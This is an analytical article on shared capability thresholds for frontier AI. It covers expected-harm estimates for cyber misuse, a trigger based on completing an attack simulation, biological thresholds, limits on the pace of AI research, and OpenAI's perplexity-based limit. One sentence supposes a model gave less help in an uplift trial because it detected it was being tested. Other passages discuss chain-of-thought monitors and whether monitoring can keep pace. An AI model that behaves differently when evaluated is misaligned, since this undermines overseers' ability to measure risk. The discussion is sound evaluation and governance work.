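Anthropic wrote its own threshold and has full access to its models, so it should find the wording easier to apply than anyone else. But when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI. (ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for the safeguards attached to the lower of its two biological thresholds.) Ho and Berg explain that this is hard because, although a low score on the usual biology benchmarks is reassuring, a high one is "highly ambiguous". The benchmarks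 may be poor predictors of what an amateur could do with the model.

Anthropic's wording has since become firmer. In July 2026 it wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", where CB-1 is the current name for the lower threshold. It used almost the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This makes clear which safeguards apply, but Anthropic can treat a model as having a capability without having found that it does.

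The current threshold is less specific than the 2025 version in that it no longer compares the model's help with the online resources available in 2023.

Anthropic reworded its higher threshold in May 2026. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, it called the change a clarification and said it believed its earlier arguments for why models fell short would still work. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it by comparing a test result with the old and new wording, because neither version specifies a test. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, urges Anthropic to develop new evaluations for this threshold with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

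### How far shared wording goes

Shared wording works well for models that are far from the threshold. If the new model in the example had left every success rate unchanged, it would have fallen short under all eight readings, and if it had raised every rate to 90%, it would have crossed the threshold under all eight. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2024, when models did badly enough on easy tests to fall short of the thresholds under most interpretations. The leading models no longer fall clearly short in biology, so the choice of reading now affects whether they are judged to have crossed a threshold.

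Developers could remove much of the disagreement by stating in the threshold who the volunteers must be, what the control group may use, how long both groups have, and whether the average or the top of the confidence interval counts. They would still have to decide how large an increase is too large, which depends on the likely number of attacks and the damage they would do.

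## A common threshold calculated from test results and expected harm

The harm caused by an increase in attackers' success rate depends partly on how many people attempt an attack. Raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points adds one successful attack a year if ten people a year attempt it, and a thousand if ten thousand do. Anterola and colleagues therefore try to base a common threshold on expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success.

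*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends working backwards from harm. A developer would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would bring a model to that level, and use those capabilities as the thresholds for everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies at the time mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenders may stop them.

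### Attempts, success and harm

For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the average harm when it does. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and add up what remains over all kinds of attack. Finally they multiply by a number for the release condition. It is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's own service, 2 if anyone can download the weights, and less than 1 if the developer restricts access.

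For ransomware and network takeovers at large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume that there would be 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that half would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed. They base the 60% on Mythos Preview finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 tries. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

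The published total counts only the new attempts. It assumes the original 50,000 still succeed half the time, as if none of those attackers used the model. If they used it too and also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion. The general formula allows for this case.

### From $500 billion to 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for global spending on cybersecurity. It therefore counts the cost of defense as harm, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues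 treat as a lower bound because it excludes unreported losses.

They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm a model like Mythos Preview would add to each if the public could use it. The table combines the ten into five groups.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
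| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware, takeovers and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organizations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and national systems | $30 billion | under $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

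Releasing the model with open weights doubles the added harm to $135.8 billion. Filters that block harmful requests reduce it to $39.3 billion, and restricting the model to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion. If only the developer's own staff can use the model, the added harm is almost zero.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to

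$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{\$67.9 \text{ billion}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of what they would have under public access. The target depends directly on the estimate of total cybercrime. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, cutting access to about 7% would be enough, but if it costs $1 trillion, the developer would have to reach 0.7%.

This approach is useful for vetting because it makes "trusted access" a claim that an auditor could check by measuring how often impostors pass the identity checks, how many customer accounts thieves take over, and how much misuse the monitoring misses. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting leaves the least skilled attackers with 0.1% of the access they would otherwise have, and hostile states with 9%, because states can set up convincing front companies. With these figures, vetted access comfortably meets the target. But if the least skilled attackers kept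 3% of their access, the total would rise to about $1.1 billion and vetted access would miss the target. Nobody has published measurements that would show which figure is closer to the truth.

### How much of this is guesswork

Apart from the $500 billion total and the test score, most of the inputs are the authors' guesses, as they say repeatedly. These include the number of attempts, the harm per success, the extra attempts that AI would cause and the multipliers for each release condition. The authors chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the total isn't independent evidence for any of them.

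For example, $80 billion comes from credential phishing and account takeovers. Jackson and colleagues cite an FBI figure of just over $70 million for reported losses from phishing and spoofing in 2024. That figure excludes unreported losses, and phishing often leads to other crimes that the FBI may count separately. But $80 billion is more than a thousand times as large, so the available records do little to confirm it.

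The 60% success rate is also doubtful, because AISI's test network is undefended and the attacker starts inside it. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they instead multiply the chances of getting through each stage of an attack on a company, including the break-in. They acknowledge the gap but don't resolve it. With the lower rate, their estimate of the added harm at large companies would have been about $2.5 billion, not $18 billion.

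The test score hardly affects the total, which is a bigger problem for a common threshold. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model with GPT-5.5's 2 completions out of 10 would add $55.9 billion in harm, and a model with none would still add $49.9 billion. The totals for all three models are about fifty times the $1 billion limit or more, so the limit would rule out public access to them whatever they scored. A model that can't finish The Last Ones would probably help less with phishing too, but the test doesn't measure phishing, so the calculation doesn't lower the weaker model's expected harm to account for this.

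#### Defenders use AI too

Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. This matters most for phishing, fraud and simple malware, which make up 73% of the added harm and where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. When they instead assume that defenders cancel half of the added harm from these attacks, the total falls to $43.1 billion. Cancelling all the added harm from these attacks would still leave $18.25 billion from others.

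That test still favors the attackers because it lets defenders cancel only the harm that AI adds. A model that finds software flaws before criminals do would also prevent some of the original $500 billion in harm. If it prevented 14% of that, the benefit would outweigh all the added harm. A developer might get much of this benefit by giving the model only to vetted defenders, so the argument doesn't necessarily favor public access. Still, the $67.9 billion estimates only the harm from attackers' use of the model, not the model's overall effect.

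The paper's firmest conclusion is that the expected harm from public access would exceed the $1 billion limit whichever estimate of total cybercrime is right. This holds if only one of the other assumptions changes. If defenders cancel all the added harm from phishing, fraud and simple attacks, and the success rate at large companies is 8.4%, about $2.8 billion remains. If cybercrime also costs only $100 billion a year, the figure falls below the limit, to about $0.55 billion. Because all three changes are needed to reverse the result, the conclusion is fairly sturdy as long as the guesses about extra attempts are roughly right. Anterola and colleagues warn that those guesses could be too low, because a model that attacks by itself could make far more attempts than human criminals have time for.

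#### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from one incident, but the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point. In their estimates, only attacks on critical infrastructure and national systems cost more than $1 billion on average, and under their assumptions public access to the model would add one successful attack of this kind about every 380 years. Successful attacks on software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and the model would add one about every three years. Some of those could exceed $1 billion, so the true risk of a catastrophic incident may be a good deal higher than the 380-year figure suggests, but the calculation doesn't estimate it.

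A limit that covers more kinds of harm should usually be looser. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three. Anterola and colleagues instead add up a whole year of cybercrime and compare the total with a limit for one event.

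They also cite Koessler and colleagues to support using expected harm as the natural unit for misuse thresholds. Koessler and colleagues define risk by likelihood and severity, but they observe that regulators seem much more often to set several limits, each pairing a size of accident with an acceptable frequency. Expected harm treats a million losses of $1,000 as equal to one disaster costing $1 billion. A common threshold could distinguish between them by limiting the total harm per year and, separately, the chance of an incident above $1 billion.

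Koessler and colleagues would let estimates this uncertain inform the choice of a capability threshold but not determine it. They also warn that a company has a reason to produce low estimates once a decision depends on them. Here, it could do so just by choosing an optimistic figure for how well its vetting works. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of the path to harm, so that no one assessor controls the result.

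### Choosing the test

Anterola and colleagues follow this advice by basing their proposed trigger on a key risk indicator, a measurable signal of how close a risk is to its threshold, rather than on the dollar figures. They take three criteria for a good indicator from work on AI risk modelling led by Malcolm Murray. Leading models should not already score near the maximum on the test, independent groups should have replicated the results, and the test should measure something directly relevant to the risk.

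Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, fails the first criterion because the best models solve about 93% of it. BountyBench is harder, and models solve at most 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt, but it covers only one phase of an attack. CyberGym is a candidate if everyone runs the full set, but Anterola and colleagues reject OpenAI's version of it.

They choose The Last Ones, which comes closest to measuring a whole attack. But they concede that no independent group has replicated AISI's results, so the test doesn't fully meet the second criterion. It also meets the first criterion less well than it once did, because leading models had completed nearly 90% of its steps by August 2026.

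### A trigger of one completion

Under the proposed rule, a developer must strengthen its safeguards when its model's rate of finishing The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero". Every model would get the same harness, 100 million tokens per attempt, and a number of attempts fixed in advance.

Anterola and colleagues decide whether a rate is distinguishable from zero using the Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The trigger applies when the lower end of the range is above zero. They intend this to keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt.

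It doesn't do so. After one success in $n$ attempts, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is the success rate $p$ at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.025.$$

For one success in 10 attempts, $p$ is about 0.0025. For one success in 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.000025. It gets closer to zero as the number of attempts grows but never reaches it, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a true success rate of zero. With no successes, $p$ is exactly zero. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", so a single successful attempt is enough to change the decision.

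That makes the number of attempts very important. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of failing ten times in a row. Over sixty attempts, the chance of failing every time falls to about 5%. The table shows the chance that a model would not set off the trigger.

| True chance of finishing | 10 attempts | 60 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 55% | 5% |
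| 5% | 60% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The number of attempts is therefore part of the threshold. Ten attempts reliably catch only models that finish fairly often, while 300 also catch nearly all models that finish one time in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues require developers to fix the number in advance but don't say what it should be. Dividing 3 by the lowest success rate worth catching gives a rough number, such as 60 attempts for a rate of 5%. Those 60 attempts would cost about $5,100 at the roughly $85 per attempt that AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6.

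A rule that one success can trigger is also sensitive to mistakes in the test. If a faulty harness lets a model skip the hard steps once in sixty attempts, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Testers should at least check how the model succeeded before counting the success.

Developers could instead agree on a completion rate that matters, such as 5%, and act when the lower end of the interval is above it. This would take 3 completions in 10 attempts, or 8 in 60. Fewer models would trigger the rule by luck, but a model near the threshold could still trigger it in one test and not in another. GPT-5.5's published result of 3 completions in 10 would have triggered it, but its other result, 2 in 10, would not. The rule would therefore still need more than ten attempts.

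Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because it is harder to dispute than 5%, which someone would have to justify. They add that no model before 2026 had finished the test, so the first completion marks a real change in ability. The evidence for such a sharp change is weaker than it looks, though, because AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models only five attempts each at the full token budget. Five straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. Opus 4.5's rate was surely much lower, but we infer that from its average of 11 completed steps out of 32, not from its failure to finish.

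#### What the trigger can still separate

Several leading models had already finished The Last Ones when Anterola and colleagues published their proposal in July 2026. All of these models would get the same result under the proposed rule, even though some finish in one out of ten attempts and others in seven out of ten.

A floor is meant to bring every sufficiently capable model under some minimum safeguard, so it doesn't have to rank the leading models. A test that those models have passed can still show when another model catches up. Kimi K3, with one completion in ten attempts, is the kind of model the rule would newly cover, but such a model would often fail all ten attempts and be missed.

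For the leaders, Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels, each with its own trigger. Finding software flaws without human help ranks above completing The Last Ones, and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish ranks above both. They would track the skills separately because models improve at them at different rates. In one outside analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning flaws into working attacks, but its lead in finding flaws was less clear.

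AI has apparently reached the discovery rung for open-source software. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. This doesn't show that an AI can break into a well-defended organization.

The higher rungs are not yet usable triggers. Anterola and colleagues suggest the full CyberGym set for the discovery rung but give no pass mark, and they name no test for the top rung. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, couldn't serve as that test because it has no defenders either. Someone would have to build a network with defenders, and the industry would need to agree on a pass mark before the leading models pass that test too.

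### Why the method gives no biological threshold

In biology, the companies already use largely similar wording for the lower threshold, but Anterola and colleagues don't think this is a sufficient basis for a common threshold. They point out that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even its lower threshold. Anthropic added that its higher threshold, read literally, described help that many models already give.

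The formula itself still applies when harm is measured in casualties instead of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. The early planning stage mostly requires information, which a language model can supply. Later stages require physical materials and equipment, or practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory.

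In an invented example, a novice has a 20% chance of completing the informational stages and a 1% chance of completing the physical ones, so the overall chance is 0.2%. A model that raises the informational chance to 80% raises the overall chance to only 0.8%, because almost everyone still fails the physical stages.

Anterola and colleagues find this partly reassuring. They would count only improvements at the stages that now hold attackers back, reasoning that gains at the informational stages leave the overall chance unchanged. That is true only if novices would have got through the informational stages almost every time without AI. In the example, the overall chance quadruples, and for a harm as large as a pandemic, such an increase could matter a great deal even if the chance is small.

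They give two other reasons not to rely on the physical barriers. First, an attacker may have more than one way past a stage. If two independent ways each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Second, software for biological design, together with laboratory automation, may gradually turn some physical obstacles into informational ones.

#### The missing indicator

A threshold would need a test that is still hard for current models, that outsiders have validated, and that covers the whole path from planning to attack. Anterola and colleagues found no such test.

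| Evaluation | Room for higher scores? | Validated by others? | Covers the whole path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about planning | No | Yes | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not a fixed test | No | Nearly |

The best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test and human experts score about 22%, so the test can no longer show when a model reaches expert level, though scores can still rise. The test also covers only one stage.

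Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole path, but other groups can't replicate them and the results are hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, which is just short of the mark of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the decrease with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 might also have given less help because it detected that it was being tested.

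Even with a better test, researchers would still have to estimate the formula's other inputs. They can check an estimate of cyber risk against records of real breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of their risk have to rely on expert judgment. A panel of experts can express its uncertainty carefully and still be wrong, and there are too few past attacks to reveal the mistake.

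Anterola and colleagues describe a biological trigger that could be used once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the difficult stages, and a computer would combine their estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. The trigger would apply if the increase in the overall chance of success exceeded an agreed level, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile. This seems to mean that the developer would have to act even if only one scenario in ten showed a doubling or more. If the rule used the 10th percentile instead, nine in ten would have to show it. The choice of percentile therefore determines how much doubt a developer may tolerate, and differences in that tolerance were one of the main reasons that companies with similar evidence reached different verdicts.

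### A network of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues, who also draw on Koessler and colleagues, object to thresholds that sort models into "risky" and "safe" at a single cut-off. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and the arrows show how one affects another. Experts and test results supply the initial probabilities. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

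Anterola and colleagues use phishing as their worked example. It accounts for more of the added harm in their calculation than any other kind of attack. In their illustrative network, whether an employee opens a malicious message depends partly on the model's skill with language and the quality of email filters.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a model writes as persuasively as an expert, and that half of all companies have good filters. An employee opens an expert message 40% of the time with poor filters and 10% with good ones. For an ordinary message, the figures are 12% and 3%. The expected share of messages opened is then about 13%. If a new test raises the chance that the model writes like an expert to 90%, that share rises to 23%. If every company then installs good filters, it falls to 9%, which is lower than at the start even though the model is as capable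 as before.

A network can therefore include the defensive uses of AI that Anterola and colleagues set to zero. In one experiment described by Jackson and colleagues, people clicked on 54% of fully automated, personalized phishing messages, matching the rate for human experts, compared with 12% of traditional ones. The experimenters also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect about 97% of phishing messages without a false alarm. An estimate that used only the click rate would make the model look much more dangerous than one that also included its detection rate.

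Researchers can also use the network backwards, starting from an unacceptable outcome and asking which changes would make it most likely or which defense would reduce the risk most. Anterola and colleagues' simpler calculation has the advantage that anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. They used a single figure for each input and left the proper treatment of uncertainty for later.

But a network needs more inputs than the formula, and evidence about AI-assisted attacks is scarce. Jackson and colleagues point out that no standard way exists to turn a test score into a probability, so two developers could enter the same score from a common suite and get different risks. Security companies, which publish much of the data, may exaggerate threats that help them sell products. Researchers would also have to revise the network's structure regularly as attacks change.

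Jackson and colleagues give no numerical threshold, so a group of developers that adopted their network would still have to choose the probability at which to act.

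## Shared limits on general capability and on the pace of AI research

The expected-harm formula can't be applied to automated AI research because there are no attacks to count. If AI models speed up the development of better models, cyber and biological dangers may arrive sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare. New models may also become harder to understand and control. Anterola and colleagues don't think anyone can yet model the harm from something unprecedented, so they tie the threshold for automated AI research to how fast AI is improving. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader shared limit on how capable models become overall.

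### What three companies count as too fast

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each written a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Company | How fast | For how long | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate expected without significant AI contributions | Two years' progress in one year | It is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling |
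| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Not stated | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the speed-up |

Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily improve their models twice as fast.

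Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that all three companies could accept: a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This is OpenAI's threshold with "several" read as three. They argue that it matches Anthropic's threshold in one respect, the extra progress a company makes beyond what the trend would have given it. That is the speed minus one, times the duration:

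$$(2-1)\times 12 = 12 \text{ months}, \qquad (5-1)\times 3 = 12 \text{ months}.$$

A company that progresses at five times the trend rate for three months and then returns to trend makes 15 + 9 = 24 months of progress in a year, so it also meets Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace. But a company that only doubles its pace for a year meets Anthropic's threshold without reaching five times trend. Anterola and colleagues chose the threshold that takes more advanced AI to cross because a common minimum has to be one that every company already accepts.

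The common minimum is therefore the more permissive of the two. A company could run at four times trend for a year, gain three extra years of progress, and never trigger it. A rule based on total extra progress, such as twelve months ahead of trend however long that took, would apply to this company. It would also apply to a company that ran 10% faster than trend for ten years, which seems much less alarming.

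### Measuring the pace

The first of three steps in measuring the pace is to score a company's models on a scale that covers several years. Anterola and colleagues choose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks of varying difficulty. It can compare old models with new ones, and it can still register improvement as long as models haven't reached the top score on all of its benchmarks.

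The next step is to fit a trend to the company's scores over a fixed past period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If the period moved forward each year, steady acceleration would keep raising the trend, and the company might never appear to exceed it.

Finally, the assessor divides the newest model's gain over an earlier one by the time between their releases, and compares the result with the trend. The releases must be at least three months apart.

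Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before it. For the trend, they used the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

$$\frac{16/134}{16/357} \approx 2.66$$

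Anthropic was improving its models at 2.66 times the trend rate, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175 to do so.

The result depends heavily on a few numbers that Anterola and colleagues read from a PDF. If the earlier models had gained 14 points instead of 16, the ratio would have been 3.0. The result also depends on release dates, as they acknowledge. If Mythos Preview had scored 175, holding it back for two more months would have reduced the measured pace from five times the trend to about three and a half times. Anthropic would have avoided the trigger by delaying the release, even though it would have had the same model at the same time.

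The index's points also may not represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. "Five times faster" has a clear meaning only if a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of the index changes little when Epoch AI uses different benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that each point represents the same amount of progress.

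The measurement also lags, because researchers made the gain before the new model was available to help them. By the time the trigger applies, they may already be working even faster.

### Readings close to two

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed researchers and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

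The table compares their estimates with others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* is the source for the two estimates from Anthropic's system cards.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview | 2.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
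| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |

None of these is near five. If the proposed trigger had been in force, Anthropic would not have had to act, and hardly anyone could have disputed that. Yet a year at 1.9 times the old rate produces about eleven months of extra progress, almost as much as the twelve months that Anterola and colleagues used to equate the two thresholds.

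It is much less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. After METR published its assessment in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

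Whether Anthropic has crossed its April threshold could depend on the baseline. The April wording compares the current pace with what it would have been without significant help from AI, while Anterola and colleagues compare it with the past trend. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. The current pace would be only about 1.7 times that, which is below the April threshold. Anthropic has since revised the threshold, and METR's 80% is very uncertain.

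METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. OpenAI, however, attributes its own steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. A trigger that requires AI to be the cause could therefore treat two equally fast companies differently. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a company might need stronger safeguards whatever the cause, since faster progress makes other AI risks worse.

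Outsiders also can't reproduce METR's result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who applied the trigger to public models alone would have missed some of the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

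Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to any trigger that depends on the details of a company's research. A single score for each internal model would reveal less, and OpenAI has proposed sharing one.

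### Perplexity as a common measure

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Testers give it text it hasn't seen in training and record the probability $p_i$ it gave to each token that actually came next. Its average loss over $n$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

This is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is $e^L$. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

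On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third column of the table converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
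| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

The improvements look small, but Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that later training mainly draws them out. He worries that models will soon find better methods of pretraining, much as they suddenly began to solve mathematics problems. Better models would then find further improvements, possibly from 2027, and he doubts that monitoring work would keep up.

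He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He doesn't say what the first limit should be. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

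On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, repeated the idea in the post where the company complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing other laboratories' standards. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first criterion for going further to be whether people can monitor the models. This post did not specify a limit either. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

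This kind of limit would avoid some problems with measuring the pace. A company that doubled its speed and stayed there would still reach the limit, only later than one that went five times faster. Nobody would have to estimate a trend or work out how much of the research AI had done. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, so they could stop before crossing the limit, whereas the five-times trigger applies only after months of rapid progress.

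A perplexity limit would also be harder to get around than a limit on computing power, because a more efficient pretraining method should improve the model's perplexity score.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes the most serious objection, which is that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores, yet GPT-5.5 was among the first models to finish The Last Ones.

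A limit on perplexity alone could even encourage developers to pursue progress that perplexity doesn't measure. A company that had reached the limit could spend its computing power on reasoning instead of pretraining, and its models might become much more dangerous while their scores stayed the same. OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. But developers would then have to agree on those evaluations and on the scores that matter, so they would still need common thresholds for particular hazards.

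Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers similarly say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Pachocki still argues that better prediction leads to entirely new abilities, including ones nobody is testing for yet. This is a good reason to use a general measure as well as hazard benchmarks, but it doesn't help developers choose the limit.

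An older forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, suggests why choosing a limit is hard. A smooth curve may be the average of hundreds or thousands of skills that each improve suddenly at different points. It can then be easy to extend the curve but still impossible to tell from it when a model will learn to break into computers. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. OpenAI's mathematics results came at 0.76, but this doesn't show that the lower perplexity caused them, since OpenAI was also improving other parts of its models.

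The last difficulty Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so log-perplexity can't reach zero. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. As models approach the minimum, smaller changes in the score will represent larger gains in ability, so developers can't space successive limits evenly.

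### Agreeing on the text and the units

Developers would also have to measure perplexity in the same way. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal codebase, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says third parties can't verify them. The choice of text matters a lot. Pachocki notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Toby Ord, another critic, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits it had little test data.

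Even on identical text, two equally good models can get different scores because they divide it into tokens differently. Suppose each has a total loss of 300 nats on the same 1,000-byte file. A model that divides the file into 300 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 per token, while one that uses 250 longer tokens averages 1.2. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests reporting bits per byte, which converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the length of the file. Both models would then score about 0.43.

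With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset. It reported 0.819, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers can be compared directly because the two companies' models use the same tokenizer. Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft's access to the dataset was a special case.

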